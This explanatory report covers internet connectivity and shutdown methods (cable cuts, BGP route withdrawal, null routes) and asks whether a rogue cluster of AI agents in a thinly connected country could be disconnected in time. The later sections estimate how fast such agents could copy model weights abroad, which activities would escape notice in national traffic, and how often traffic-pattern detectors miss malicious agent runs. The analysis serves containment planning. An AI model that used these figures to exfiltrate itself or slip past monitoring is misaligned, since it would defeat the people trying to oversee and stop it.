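# Submarine cables, internet shutdowns and remote AI clusters: could a thin link be cut in time?

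## How a country connects to the internet and how it is cut off

A country connects to the global internet through fibre-optic cables on the seabed, fibre across land borders, and satellites. Many countries have only a few such links, and in some, a single state-controlled company runs the equipment that carries nearly all traffic across the border. Anchors, fishing gear and earthquakes break cables by accident. Governments also cut links on purpose, often during protests or wars. In this report, "internet shutdown" means a nationwide loss of international access on a government's orders, though some writers also use the term for blocked apps and slowed connections.

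The same links matter for AI safety. AI models run on large groups of servers, which a company can put almost anywhere that has electricity and a connection. If AI systems on servers in a country with few links began to act outside the control of the people responsible for them, they would have to use those links to reach the rest of the world, and someone might be able to stop them there. Whether that would work depends on how traffic leaves the country.

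### The path of a message

When a server in a data centre in a small coastal country sends a message to a user abroad, it splits the message into packets, each carrying the address of its destination. The data centre's router sends the packets over the domestic network to the international gateway, the equipment through which the country's traffic crosses its border. From there they go to a landing station, a building near the shore. Sherman explains in *Cybersecurity under the Ocean* that the station terminates the submarine cable, supplies it with power and connects it to other networks. He adds that the cable and the station can belong to different companies, so more than one party may be able to take a cable out of service.

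The submarine cable is about as wide as a garden hose for most of its length. Lasers at one end send pulses of light through glass fibres to receivers at the other. Tim Stronge, research chief of the telecoms data firm TeleGeography, told the US Congress that such cables carry over 99% of intercontinental data (*Opening Statement of Tim Stronge*, 2025). On the far shore, a second landing station passes the packets on towards an upstream provider, a network that sells other networks their connection to the rest of the internet. The upstream provider delivers them to the user's provider, directly or through further networks. Replies do not always return by the same route.

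A landlocked country's internet traffic crosses the border in overland fibre and runs through a neighbour's territory to a cable landing station on the coast. The upkeep and security of this fibre then depend on the neighbour's government and cable operators, according to the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access. Nepal, for example, gets most of its capacity through India. The Indian company Airtel supplies about 70% and Tata another 20%, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Nationwide internet outage raises concerns over outstanding dues* (2025). Countries with a coast can also depend on their neighbours. *Xaminer* (2024), which describes a tool that matches internet addresses to the cables behind them, found that countries also rely on their neighbours' submarine cables to reach third countries.

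A satellite connection skips most of the path. A dish near the server sends packets to a satellite, which relays them to a ground station connected to the internet. If the ground station is in another country, the traffic does not pass through the national gateway. Stronge estimates that satellite capacity costs about 2,800 times as much as the same capacity on a cable, and he regards satellites as an emergency backup that cannot replace cables.

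### A small example network

Routers direct the packets that cables carry. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network under one operator with its own routing policy and number. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) sets out the standard.

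Suppose the data centre is AS 64500 and holds the 256 addresses from 203.0.113.0 to 203.0.113.255, a block that engineers write as 203.0.113.0/24. The state gateway company is AS 64501, and its foreign upstream provider is AS 64502. (These numbers belong to ranges that standards bodies reserve for examples.) The data centre's router announces the block to the gateway. The gateway adds its own AS number and passes the announcement to the upstream provider, which adds its own and passes it to its neighbours. Routers abroad then have an entry for the block with the path 64502, 64501, 64500. When the user's network has a packet for 203.0.113.7, it looks up this entry and forwards the packet towards AS 64502.

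Announcements sent to the rest of the world let traffic come in, and the data centre relies on announcements from the rest of the world to send traffic out. A cut can therefore stop traffic in one direction and leave the other open.

A router can also hold a null route, a rule that discards traffic. DENOG, the German network operators' group, describes the usual arrangement, in which the router sends packets for certain addresses to a special interface that drops them. The sender gets no error message. BGP may still announce the addresses as reachable, because a router's announcements and its handling of packets are configured separately.

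### Four ways to disconnect the country

The gateway company can withdraw the BGP routes. Its router sends the upstream provider an update that lists 203.0.113.0/24 as withdrawn, the update spreads, and routers abroad lose their path to the data centre. To disconnect the country, the company does this for every domestic block, or the government orders each domestic network to do it. Disconnecting and reconnecting are both configuration changes. Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, counted roughly 2,500 address blocks that disappeared within 20 minutes during Egypt's 2011 shutdown. When the routes came back five days later, background traffic from Egypt returned to about its old level within roughly half an hour. Outsiders can watch these route changes because two public projects, RouteViews and RIPE NCC's Routing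 Information Service, collect BGP updates from networks around the world.

However, a data centre may still be able to send traffic after its routes are withdrawn, even though it cannot receive replies. Dainotti and colleagues saw this in the stray traffic that infected Egyptian computers sent to unused addresses abroad. Some computers carried a worm that scanned random addresses without instructions, and part of that scanning continued through the shutdown. Others belonged to a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under remote command. These appear to have lost contact with their controller, and they joined a worldwide scan only after the routes returned. One-way traffic is enough for a program that needs no reply, but not for logging in to a distant computer or fetching a web page.

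The gateway company can discard traffic without changing the BGP announcements. It installs a null route for 203.0.113.0/24, which drops packets from abroad when they reach the border. A null route matches a packet's destination, so the company needs another rule, covering foreign destinations, to stop what the data centre sends out. Deleting the rules restores service about as quickly as adding them cut it off. Observers who rely on BGP see nothing unusual. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that during Iran's 2026 shutdowns, the share of the country's address blocks being announced stayed within a few percentage points of normal. To detect such a cut, outsiders have to send test packets into the country or measure the traffic coming out.

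The upstream provider can discard traffic in the same way, and a network can use a standard method to ask it to. *BLACKHOLE Community* (King, Dietzel and colleagues, 2016) defines a tag that a network attaches to a BGP announcement to ask its neighbour to drop all traffic to an address block. Operators use it to protect their links when an attacker floods one address. The neighbour should comply only if it agreed to beforehand and if the requesting network has authority to advertise those addresses. In the example, the gateway company could send such a request about 203.0.113.0/24. A foreign government or a worried AI company could not, so it would have to persuade an operator on the path.

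Someone can also switch off or break the physical link. The operator of the cable or landing station can switch it off, and can restore it by restarting the equipment. This used to require staff on site, but Sherman describes operators moving to management software that lets employees alter the optical signals remotely, which also gives hackers a way in. Breaking a link requires no authorization. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022), a guide from the digital rights group Access Now, reports that unknown people cut fibre with an axe during Malawi's elections in May 2019.

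Repair times vary widely. When Airtel's fibre broke on Indian soil near the Nepali border on 24 May 2024, service in Nepal had largely returned the same day, according to Dinesh (2024), in *Fresh internet disruption today but was restored soon, what happened?* At sea, repairs take a month and a half to begin on average worldwide, according to Stronge, and much of that time is spent waiting for permits. A ship then has to sail to the fault, lift both ends of the cable and join each glass fibre separately. Severing a submarine cable to isolate a data centre is therefore likely to leave everyone else who depends on that cable cut off for weeks.

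To an outside observer, a cable failure can look like a government-ordered shutdown. Under Rekhter and colleagues' BGP standard, when the connection between two routers closes, each drops all the routes it learned from the other, so the addresses disappear from the global tables just as they would after a deliberate withdrawal. This is one reason Björksten rates physical shutdowns as hard to characterise. Measurements show that the network is down, but they are much less useful for determining whether the cause was an accident, poor maintenance or intent. In Malawi, the timing and locations of the cuts suggested that they were intentional.

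Finally, the upstream provider can refuse to carry the traffic. It closes its BGP connection with the gateway company or disables the port, and needs no cooperation from anyone inside the country. Airtel did this to private Nepali internet providers at about 5 pm on 2 May 2024 over unpaid bills. *Internet disruption in Nepal as Indian firm cuts services* (Prasain, 2024) reports that Airtel restored service after about five hours, once Nepal's regulator promised to sort out the payments. The providers had not paid partly because their own government would not let them send the money abroad until they settled a tax dispute. The outage monitor NetBlocks saw 18 providers lose most or all of their bandwidth, according to *Nepal faces widespread internet outages over India payment dispute* (Al Arabiya, 2024). State-owned Nepal Telecom, which also bought capacity from Airtel but owed it nothing,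 stayed online. An upstream provider can therefore cut off only some of its customers in a country.

Observers can see routes vanish or move to another provider, and connections slow down when a second provider takes over the load. They often can't see why a provider has refused service. After a later outage in Nepal that lasted 47 minutes, The Kathmandu Post quoted an industry representative who did not believe an underground cable could have been repaired so quickly, while unnamed insiders thought the outage was a warning about debts.

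These methods also differ in how narrowly they can be applied. A withdrawal or a null route can cut off just the data centre's 256 addresses and leave a nearby hospital online, which makes it much easier to order. But software in the data centre could still reach the internet outside the country if it could pass its traffic through another computer in the country with a different address. A nationwide cut would prevent this, but it would also disconnect everyone else.

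### Thin, single and severable links

People who call a country's connection fragile can mean different things. A link is thin if it has low capacity, single if its traffic has no alternative path, and severable if an identifiable party can disconnect it. A link can have any one of these properties without the others.

An island with one modern cable has a single link, but not necessarily a thin one, because the cable may be able to carry far more data than the islanders use. A satellite dish on the same island is a thin link by comparison, and the satellite operator can cut it off but the national gateway company cannot. In 2011 Egypt had several large submarine cable systems, so its link was neither thin nor single. But Dainotti and colleagues note that most of the circuits, perhaps all, ran to one exchange in Cairo, which also housed the state telecoms company's main connections. This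 made Egypt's international connection about as easy to cut as that of a country with one cable. Stronge argues that having many cables also gives little protection against accidents if they all come ashore in the same few places.

Whether a link can be cut also depends on who is trying to cut it. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that several networks that seemed to have survived Iran's shutdowns had reached the internet through foreign providers all along, so their traffic never crossed the gateway where the state was discarding packets. Iran's gateway company therefore could not cut them off, though their foreign providers presumably could.

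### Remote clusters and rogue clusters

A remote cluster is a group of AI servers in a place with few international links. A company might choose such a place for ordinary reasons, such as cheap electricity or a cool climate. A rogue cluster is a remote cluster running AI systems that act outside the control of their developers and operators. There are two arguments that a rogue cluster at the end of one cable would be fairly harmless, and they need separate answers. One is that the cable is a bottleneck, and the other is that someone could always cut it.

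The first question is whether the link has enough capacity to act through, which depends on the action. Sending emails or typing commands into a distant computer takes very little data, but copying the files of a large AI model takes a great deal. A thin link might block the copying but hardly slow the emails.

The second question is whether people would cut the link before the cluster had done its damage or moved somewhere else. Someone has to notice the problem, find a party able to sever the link, and get that party to act and to hold firm while customers complain. The technical step is quick, but in Nepal the rest was slow. Prasain reports that Indian suppliers had threatened in December 2023 to suspend service from 1 January, but Airtel did not do so until May, after a written warning the week before. A company collecting a debt has good reason to be patient, so this is weak evidence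 of how quickly people would act in an emergency. Still, Airtel knew who its customers were and what they owed, and it needed nobody's permission to disconnect them. Whoever had to deal with a rogue cluster might have none of those advantages.

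## How many countries depend on a few links, and how often governments cut them

At least 50 countries have one submarine cable or none, but that figure includes landlocked Switzerland as well as the island nation of Tuvalu. Counts of exposed countries vary depending on whether they measure exposure to a broken cable, a fault at one landing site, or an order from an official. Counts of shutdowns also vary, mostly because trackers disagree about what makes one event.

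### Countries with one cable or none

Lane Burdette of TeleGeography counts 607 submarine cable systems in service in September 2026, the most in two decades, and another 102 planned (*How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, 2026). Singapore, Japan and Indonesia each have more than 30 cables, while five island states have only one each, according to the consumer-technology site Comparitech.

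That count, from 2026, covers 48 sovereign states with no territory on a continent. It includes Taiwan but excludes Australia, dependencies such as Guernsey, and every mainland country. A coastal African state with one cable would therefore not be counted. The article also mentions "a further seven" island states that depend on a single international system, but does not explain how they relate to the five. It is safest to treat five as a minimum.

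Even a country with one cable can have several points of failure. Tuvalu's cable is a 668 km branch off a larger regional system, so a fault on the branch or the trunk can take the country offline. Nauru's traffic passes through a chain of regional systems on its way to Guam. These extra points of failure would help someone trying to isolate a data centre in such a country, because operators further along the route may be able to disconnect it without help from the islanders.

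More islands may soon have connections of this kind. In ITU's *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), more than 160 experts convened by the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency for digital technologies) and a cable industry committee found that many small island states and least developed countries depend heavily on a few cables. Among other remedies, they propose building branching points into big new trunk cables so that small countries can connect cheaply. A branch would protect an island that already has a cable against a break in that cable, but an island whose only connection is a branch would still depend on the trunk.

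Most countries with no submarine cable are landlocked. The Internet Society counts 45 landlocked countries in an undated article that describes plans for 2025, and all of them rely on fibre through their neighbours. The five islands bring the total without a cable to 50, roughly a quarter of the world's states. Switzerland is among the 50, but it has plenty of fibre into several rich neighbours. Most of the exposed landlocked countries are among the 32 that the UN classes as developing. In 22 of those 32, the Internet Society's index of internet resilience is lower than the average of the country's neighbours. Uzbekistan and Bhutan score above their neighbours' average, so landlocked countries aren't always less resilient than the countries around them.

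A country that connects to the internet through a neighbour can lose service when the neighbour's government orders a shutdown. During Cameroon's shutdown in 2025, the Central African Republic also lost service, although its own government had not ordered a shutdown. Rosson and Anthonio classify this as a cross-border shutdown in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, Access Now's annual shutdown report, published in March 2026.

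A country can limit the effects of such a loss by keeping copies of popular services on domestic servers. In 15 of the landlocked developing countries, users can reach at least half of the 1,000 most popular web services that way, according to the Internet Society. These copies also make a cut less damaging for whoever orders it, because fewer people lose everything they use.

### Why counts of operators rank countries differently

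The number of cables serving a country helps show how vulnerable it is to damage from anchors and earthquakes. How easily an official could disconnect the country is better measured by the number of organisations that would have to obey. The two counts can put the same country at opposite ends of a ranking. Egypt looked robust in 2011 by its number of cables, but most of its circuits ran to one exchange in Cairo.

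Two Indian companies supply most of Nepal's internet capacity, and in 2024 one of them was able to disconnect many of the country's internet providers. The number of these suppliers is therefore the most useful measure of Nepal's dependence. Nepal has no submarine cables, which puts it at the bottom of any cable ranking, while a count of its many providers would make it look much safer.

Many providers can also share one cable or landing station. When Cameroon went offline in 2025, both the state telecoms company Camtel and private providers blamed a technical fault at a landing station. Whether or not that was true, the explanation is plausible only because customers of several companies depend on the same station.

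Cable counts also ignore ownership. Eighteen telecoms companies own SEA-ME-WE 5, a cable between Europe and Asia, while Global Cloud Xchange alone owns FALCON, which lands in eight countries around the Gulf. A foreign government that wanted to shut down a cable would probably find it easier to pressure one owner than eighteen, although in both cases the operator of the local landing station might act faster. Cuba's total includes a US government cable from Guantanamo Bay to Florida, which is presumably of no use to ordinary Cubans.

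### Cables that come ashore together

Several cables give less protection if they land in the same place. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how often they do. It uses TeleGeography's public map from August 2026 to select 68 cable systems with 606 landing points, and groups them into twelve corridors, each an intercontinental route such as Europe to Asia through the Red Sea. Two cables in a corridor count as sharing a landing zone if both have landing points inside one coastal zone with a radius of 25 km.

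By this rule, the share of pairs with a common zone is lowest in the transatlantic corridor, at 31%. It is 52% across the Pacific, 57% for West Africa, 71% for East Africa, and 81% for both the Red Sea and Australia. In the East Asia and India–Gulf corridors every pair shares a zone, though each corridor has only six pairs. The choice of radius matters little, since using 10 km or 50 km instead changes no corridor's share by more than 20 percentage points. The most crowded zones are at Tuas in Singapore and Chikura in Japan, with eleven systems each.

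As a control, Sahoo and Acharya applied the same rule to 2,625 pairs of cables from different corridors, and 10.3% of those shared a zone. Some of the control pairs do land at the same hubs, so the control rate is if anything too high. They also tested the rule on eleven pairs of cables that failed in the same event in 2024, and it flagged ten.

The ten out of eleven result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Six of the pairs come from a single event off West Africa, in which four cables failed. Two others involve SEA-ME-WE 5, which the paper's description of the Red Sea incident does not list among the damaged cables. The rule would also flag about seven of eleven pairs drawn at random from the same corridors in the same proportions. The study is therefore good evidence that cables bunch together on the coast, but only modest evidence that this bunching predicts which cables will fail together.

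The rule missed one case, in November 2024, when a suspected dragged anchor damaged two Baltic cables about a day apart. Their landing points are 357 km apart, but their routes cross at sea, where the map is only schematic and the rule does not apply.

This also limits what anyone can conclude about a particular path. Suppose an AI company in East Africa buys one circuit on the SEACOM cable and a backup on EASSy. Sahoo and Acharya report that both cables land at Mombasa, Djibouti and Mtunzini, but not whether the company's two circuits come ashore at the same place or share a trench on the way to its building. The company has to ask the carriers for that information.

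A landing zone 50 km across can also contain several landing stations with different owners. An earthquake might damage them all, but a single shutdown order might not reach them all. High figures in this study therefore show that a corridor is vulnerable to accidents, but they are much weaker evidence that its links could be cut deliberately.

Inland buildings differ because their managers can cut the power. Sahoo and Acharya compared the facilities that 47 large network operators list in a public registry. Operators in the same region overlapped about four times as much as operators in different regions, and 18 of the 47 listed the same campus in Marseille. Operators report their own sites, so the real overlap could be higher or lower.

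Outsiders would find it hard to discover shared links by watching BGP. The same paper tested whether networks that depend on cables damaged together withdraw routes in the same minute. None of twelve pairs did, while randomly shifted data produced such coincidences 44% of the time. After a cable break, withdrawals tend to come in staggered bursts.

Cables crowd together in large part because sharing a route saves money. ITU's experts estimate that following an established route, with its existing landing stations and permits, saves 15–30% of the cost of opening a new one, and a transatlantic cable can cost about $250 million. At least 17 cables, carrying an estimated 17–20% of global internet traffic, pass through the Bab el-Mandeb, a strait less than 14 miles wide at the mouth of the Red Sea. The added risk from this crowding falls largely on countries that had no say in the route.

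### What the shutdown records count

Governments often cut internet access, but most of these cuts are not national. Rosson and Anthonio documented 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports that the Internet Society's separate record lists 916 events in 61 countries over seven years, of which 70.8% lasted a day or less.

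The two organisations use the same broad definition, which includes blocked apps and local cuts as well as national blackouts. But 916 events over seven years is about 131 a year, less than half of Access Now's total for 2025. The gap is probably due in part to how they find events. Access Now's staff check reports by hand through local media, UN contacts and regional partners, according to Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026). Access Now's coalition of more than 366 organisations also helps it hear about small local cuts that network measurements miss. Its 2025 list has 95 shutdowns in Myanmar, including one in a single township.

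Several governments turn off the internet during school exams to prevent cheating, and this time Access Now has the lower count. It counts one shutdown per exam period, which gives 11 for 2025, six of them in Iraq. Those six covered 36 nationwide cuts and another 16 in Iraqi Kurdistan. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports 59 exam shutdowns for the same year. If it counted each of Iraq's cuts separately, that would explain nearly all of the gap.

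A count of events can also obscure how long disruptions last. Access Now lists Togo only once for 2025, but the authorities there slowed the internet until it was nearly unusable from 9 am to midnight every day for more than two months, and also blocked several apps.

Trackers sometimes disagree about whether a shutdown happened. Rosson and Anthonio treat Cameroon's 2025 disruption as deliberate. The Internet Society lists what appears to be the same outage as unclear, citing both the providers' explanation about the landing station and activists' accusations. In Kenya in 2024, providers blamed submarine cables for a disruption during protests, but the Internet Society's researchers consider it a likely shutdown. Outside India, where the law requires authorities to publish shutdown orders, governments publicly acknowledged only a third of protest-related shutdowns in 2025.

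Nationwide cuts are a minority in the Internet Society's record. Regional shutdowns make up 55.8% of its 916 events, which leaves at most about 405 for nationwide cuts and blocked services together. India accounts for 404 events, almost all of them regional. India and Myanmar make up just over half of the 2025 total in Access Now's list.

In the Internet Society's record, which ends before Iran's shutdowns of 2026, 83.1% of nationwide cuts lasted a day or less, and the longest lasted 102 days. Many of the short cuts were probably exam cuts, which officials schedule in advance and lift on time, so these figures don't show that governments typically reconnect within a day in an emergency. Tanzania's nationwide blackout during the election protests of October 2025 lasted five days.

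Exam shutdowns are better evidence that governments can cut their countries off. A government that does so 36 times between May and September evidently has a working procedure and knows whom to call. Before an unplanned cut, someone would still have to decide to make it, and the exam shutdowns don't show how long that would take.

Some nationwide shutdowns would barely affect a data centre. Sudan turned off mobile internet across the country during part of its exam period in July 2025. Servers that reach the border through fibre don't need the mobile network, so a rogue cluster could have stayed online while most of the population was offline. Even the small number of nationwide shutdowns therefore probably overstates how often governments have cut the kind of link a data centre uses.

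A company choosing a site can take some reassurance from a country having had no internet shutdowns, but less if a bordering country has had one. Among countries with no earlier shutdown in the Internet Society's data, 9.5% had their first in a year after a bordering country had one, compared with about 1% otherwise. The Internet Society warns that this doesn't show that one country's shutdown causes another's, since neighbours often share wars and crises.

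Rosson and Anthonio found that actors outside the affected country or territory imposed 18 shutdowns in 2025. The figure includes side effects such as the Central African outage, so it doesn't measure how often outsiders cut off a country on purpose.

### Where AI computing overlaps with weak links

The countries with the thinnest connections host little of the world's AI computing. Most of the largest AI data centres are in the United States and China, which have many international links. Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they keep at each site, so any comparison by country is rough. But Tuvalu, Nauru and Kiribati clearly couldn't host a large cluster, which needs far more electricity than any of them generates. Most landlocked developing countries would also struggle to power one.

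The overlap grows if it includes countries whose cables share landing zones or whose governments have a record of shutdowns. Large AI data centres are under construction in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and every pair of cables in the India–Gulf corridor shares a landing zone. Four cables operate through the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard revealed in April 2026 that it had mapped the cables there, according to Comparitech. But Saudi Arabia also has a Red Sea coast, where eight systems land around Jeddah. A cluster there would be exposed to regional conflict but would not depend on a single link.

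India has a growing AI industry, and Access Now lists 65 shutdowns there in 2025. Almost all of India's shutdowns are regional, so officials have much more practice at disconnecting a district than the whole country. That practice might be very useful if they needed to cut off an AI cluster in a single building, provided that the order covered fixed lines.

Iceland, with its cool climate, cheap electricity and data-centre industry, may be the closest existing match to the remote cluster in this report. Comparitech gives it a risk score of five out of eight, the highest of any European island state. Under the site's formula, that score almost certainly means Iceland has five cables or fewer. But Iceland does not appear in Access Now's 2025 list of shutdowns, so anyone who had to cut off a data centre there could not rely on a routine like Iraq's.

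## How much link capacity a remote AI cluster would need

A cluster running 30,000 AI agents would need about 48 Mbit/s (million bits per second) to send out everything the agents write, which is slower than many home broadband lines. If each agent also opened a web page every minute, the cluster would need about 10 Gbit/s (billion bits per second), and if every agent were on a video call, 60 Gbit/s.

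An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser. The figure of 30,000 comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company said in September 2026 that about this many agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. Those agents were doing the company's own work under monitoring, so the figure is evidence only of how many agents one organisation can run at once. A rogue cluster might run far fewer. With 1,000 agents, the text would need only 1.6 Mbit/s.

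### The text that agents write

Language models read and write in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The capacity that a cluster's text needs, in bits per second, is:

agents × tokens per second × bytes per token × 8

At an assumed 50 tokens a second and 4 bytes a token, this gives 30,000 × 50 × 4 × 8, or 48 million bits per second.

Fifty tokens a second is probably too high as an average, because agents spend part of their time waiting for their tools. Anthropic's monitoring covered more than a billion agent decisions in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If 30,000 agents made all of them, each made about one decision every 80 seconds, long enough to write 4,000 tokens at a nonstop 50 tokens a second. In *GABench* (2026), a test of agents on graph-analysis problems, agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote only about 6,000 to 9,000 tokens over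 a whole machine-learning task. The comparison is rough because the two groups of agents did different work. The link capacity needed is proportional to the writing speed, so 10 tokens a second would need about 10 Mbit/s and 200 would need 192 Mbit/s.

A common rule of thumb for English is four bytes per token. Some other scripts need more bytes, while compression reduces the total. Each packet also carries addresses and other overhead, typically at least 40 bytes. This adds little to a long email, but if the cluster sent every token in its own packet, the traffic would be eleven times as large, at about 530 Mbit/s.

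Even with the right speed, 48 Mbit/s overstates how much text leaves the cluster, because agents write a lot that nobody outside needs. Much of it is reasoning, which a model writes out before it answers. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured 30 software tasks in ChatDev, a system in which several agents build a program together. Reasoning made up 21.6% of all tokens, other output 24.4%, and input the rest. So nearly half of what the models wrote was reasoning, and much of the remainder was presumably messages between the agents. If a cluster sent out everything except the reasoning, its outgoing text would fall to about 25 Mbit/s.

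The 48 Mbit/s figure also leaves out everything the agents read. In the machine-learning tasks in *GABench*, agents read between five and eighteen times as many tokens as they wrote. At eighteen times, reading would add about 860 Mbit/s if every token read came from abroad.

Most of those tokens wouldn't cross the border, because agents read the same material repeatedly. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied agents built on eight models as they fixed problems in real software. At every step, the agent sent the model the full history of the task so far. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, this repeated material was the largest category of tokens in every phase of the work. In a remote cluster, it would travel between machines in the same building. Even the largest difference in token use between problems, about 7 million tokens, comes to 28 MB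 of text, or about eleven web pages, which is little data for a cable.

### Web pages and video calls

A web page is much larger than its text because it also includes images, scripts and fonts. If each agent loaded one 2.5 MB page a minute, the cluster would download 500 pages a second, which would require 10 Gbit/s.

The page size is realistic. HTTP Archive's *Web Almanac* (2025) gives a median of 2,164 KB for mobile home pages, and CaptainDNS's *Median web page weight in 2025* reports 2,652 KB for desktop pages in late 2024. *Page weight & requests* (2026) puts the typical page at 2.3 MB, but finds that one page in four exceeds 4.5 MB. If every page were that large, the cluster would need 18 Gbit/s. These sizes are for a first visit with everything loaded, so an agent that fetches only the text, or returns to a page it has already stored, needs much less.

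A rate of one page a minute is harder to justify. Anthropic's agents seem to have made a decision about every 80 seconds, so to reach that rate they would have had to open one new page at every decision, and occasionally two. That is implausible for agents that mostly write code, though agents searching the web all day might come close.

Measured traffic gives a similar range. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded 104 GB of network traffic from 3,114 runs of agents on 20 tasks, or about 33 MB a run. Runs that assessed scientific evidence averaged 10 MB. Runs that involved cybersecurity misuse, including attacks on a deliberately insecure practice website, averaged 74 MB. If each of the 30,000 agents finished one average run an hour, together they would need 2.2 Gbit/s, and if each finished one every ten minutes they would need 13 Gbit/s. Both figures overestimate what a remote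 cluster would need, because the measured traffic includes the agents' calls to models hosted elsewhere.

If every agent were on a video call at an assumed 2 Mbit/s, the total would be 60 Gbit/s in each direction. Halving the picture quality might halve that, and voice calls at an assumed 0.1 Mbit/s would need only 3 Gbit/s. But a cluster trying to deceive or persuade people by video wouldn't need every agent on a call, and 500 simultaneous calls would fit in 1 Gbit/s. Training one model across several sites would need far more capacity than text does, because the sites have to keep exchanging large updates.

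### Copying a model to another site

A cluster's AI systems could also try to copy themselves to servers elsewhere. The time this takes, in seconds, is:

parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ capacity in bits per second

A model's files consist almost entirely of its parameters, the numbers it learns in training. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so one trillion parameters at one byte each is an assumption. Storing each parameter in two bytes doubles the transfer time. Using half a byte halves it but usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

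| Size of the files | At 48 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 TB (1 trillion parameters, half a byte each) | 23 hours | 1.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 TB (1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each) | 46 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 2 TB (1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each) | 93 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 5 TB (5 trillion parameters, 1 byte each) | 9.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

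These times assume that the copy has the whole link to itself. If the agents' own traffic takes half the capacity, each time doubles.

A thin link therefore delays the copying of a large model but doesn't prevent it. Whether the delay helps depends on how quickly people respond. Airtel warned Nepal's internet providers the week before it disconnected them in 2024, and the 46-hour copy would probably have finished between the warning and the cut. At 10 Gbit/s, a one-terabyte copy that started when Egypt's 2011 shutdown began could have finished within the 20 minutes it took for the country's address blocks to disappear.

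However, a copy of the files can't do anything until someone or something runs it on a group of powerful AI servers. Finding those servers may be harder than sending the files.

The cluster might not need to send a model's files if the same model is already running abroad, for example because its developer has published it or sells access to it. An agent could then pass on its work by sending only its instructions and notes. A million tokens of notes is about 4 MB, which takes less than a second to send at 48 Mbit/s. Thin links are therefore a much better safeguard for a model that exists in one place than for one already running abroad.

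### Comparison with national traffic

The least developed countries, a UN category, used an average of 34 kbit/s (thousand bits per second) of international bandwidth per internet user in 2021, according to ITU's *International bandwidth continues to grow strongly* (2021). Europe used ten times as much per user. The cluster's 48 Mbit/s of text equals the international traffic of about 1,400 internet users in the least developed countries.

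Shega's *International bandwidth usage* defines the ITU measure as the average use of all international links, including fibre, radio and satellite. This figure can be used to compare the cluster's traffic with everyone else's, but whether the traffic would fit depends on the cables' spare capacity.

ITU's *Unrelenting global consumption of Internet data continues to drive demand* (2022) reports that usage per user had grown by 22% a year over the previous five years. If the 2021 averages had kept growing at that rate everywhere, users in the least developed countries would average about 92 kbit/s in 2026 and Europeans about 920 kbit/s. If everyone were online, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would use about 0.9 Gbit/s and Iceland's roughly 390,000 would use about 360 Gbit/s. Nepal would use about 1,400 Gbit/s if it has 15 million internet users.

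| Cluster's activity | Share of Tuvalu's traffic | Share of Iceland's traffic | Share of Nepal's traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 48 Mbit/s | 5% | 0.01% | 0.003% |
| Web pages, 10 Gbit/s | 11 times the total | 3% | 0.7% |
| Video calls, 60 Gbit/s | 65 times the total | 17% | 4% |
| One 1 TB model copy, compared with a day's traffic | 10% | 0.03% | 0.007% |

These figures are estimates from group averages, not measurements of the three countries, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of several. ITU's totals may also be low. TeleGeography's *Used international bandwidth reaches new heights* puts world demand above 6,400 Tbit/s (trillion bits per second) in 2024, triple the 2020 level. That implies about 2,100 Tbit/s in 2020, while ITU counted 719 Tbit/s. The gap may exist because cloud and content companies, which account for almost three-quarters of TeleGeography's 2024 total, carry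 much of their traffic on private networks that national statistics miss. Iceland's true total could be well above 360 Gbit/s because of its data centres. Growth rates also differ. TeleGeography finds that demand in Africa has grown by more than 40% a year since 2020.

None of these errors would change the broad picture. In Iceland or Nepal, the text from 30,000 agents would add very little to national traffic, and even heavy web browsing would add only a modest amount. In Tuvalu, the browsing would far exceed the country's present usage. But Tuvalu couldn't power a large cluster, and a country that could would probably have, or soon buy, much more international capacity. A data centre built to serve customers abroad needs a connection good enough to serve them. One used only to train models could manage with less, since it mainly needs to bring data in and send finished models out.

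### Whether the traffic would stand out

On these estimates, someone watching only Iceland's or Nepal's total traffic would almost certainly not notice the agents' text, because national traffic varies over a day by far more than 0.01%. Video at 60 Gbit/s would be noticeable in Iceland, at about a sixth of the country's estimated average traffic, especially at night, when other people use the internet less. Copying a model at 10 Gbit/s would add about 3% to Iceland's traffic for 13 minutes.

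Most countries receive more data from abroad than they send, because their people mainly watch and read things hosted elsewhere. A model copied out of the country would be outgoing traffic, so it would make up a larger share of that traffic than the table suggests. Iceland may be an exception because of its data centres.

The operator of the cluster's own connection can monitor the cluster much better than a national agency can, because it could see a sudden increase in outgoing data that barely changed the national total. But an AI data centre that serves customers sends and receives large amounts of data all day, so a busy hour isn't evidence that its agents are out of control.

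Packet sizes and timing may be better clues than volume. Li and colleagues tested 13 methods for recognising malicious agent activity from these patterns, without reading the packets' contents. All were more than 90% accurate, but labelling every run harmless would also have scored 90%, because 189 of the 209 runs were harmless. Seven methods caught fewer than half of the 20 malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 and raised about two false alarms.

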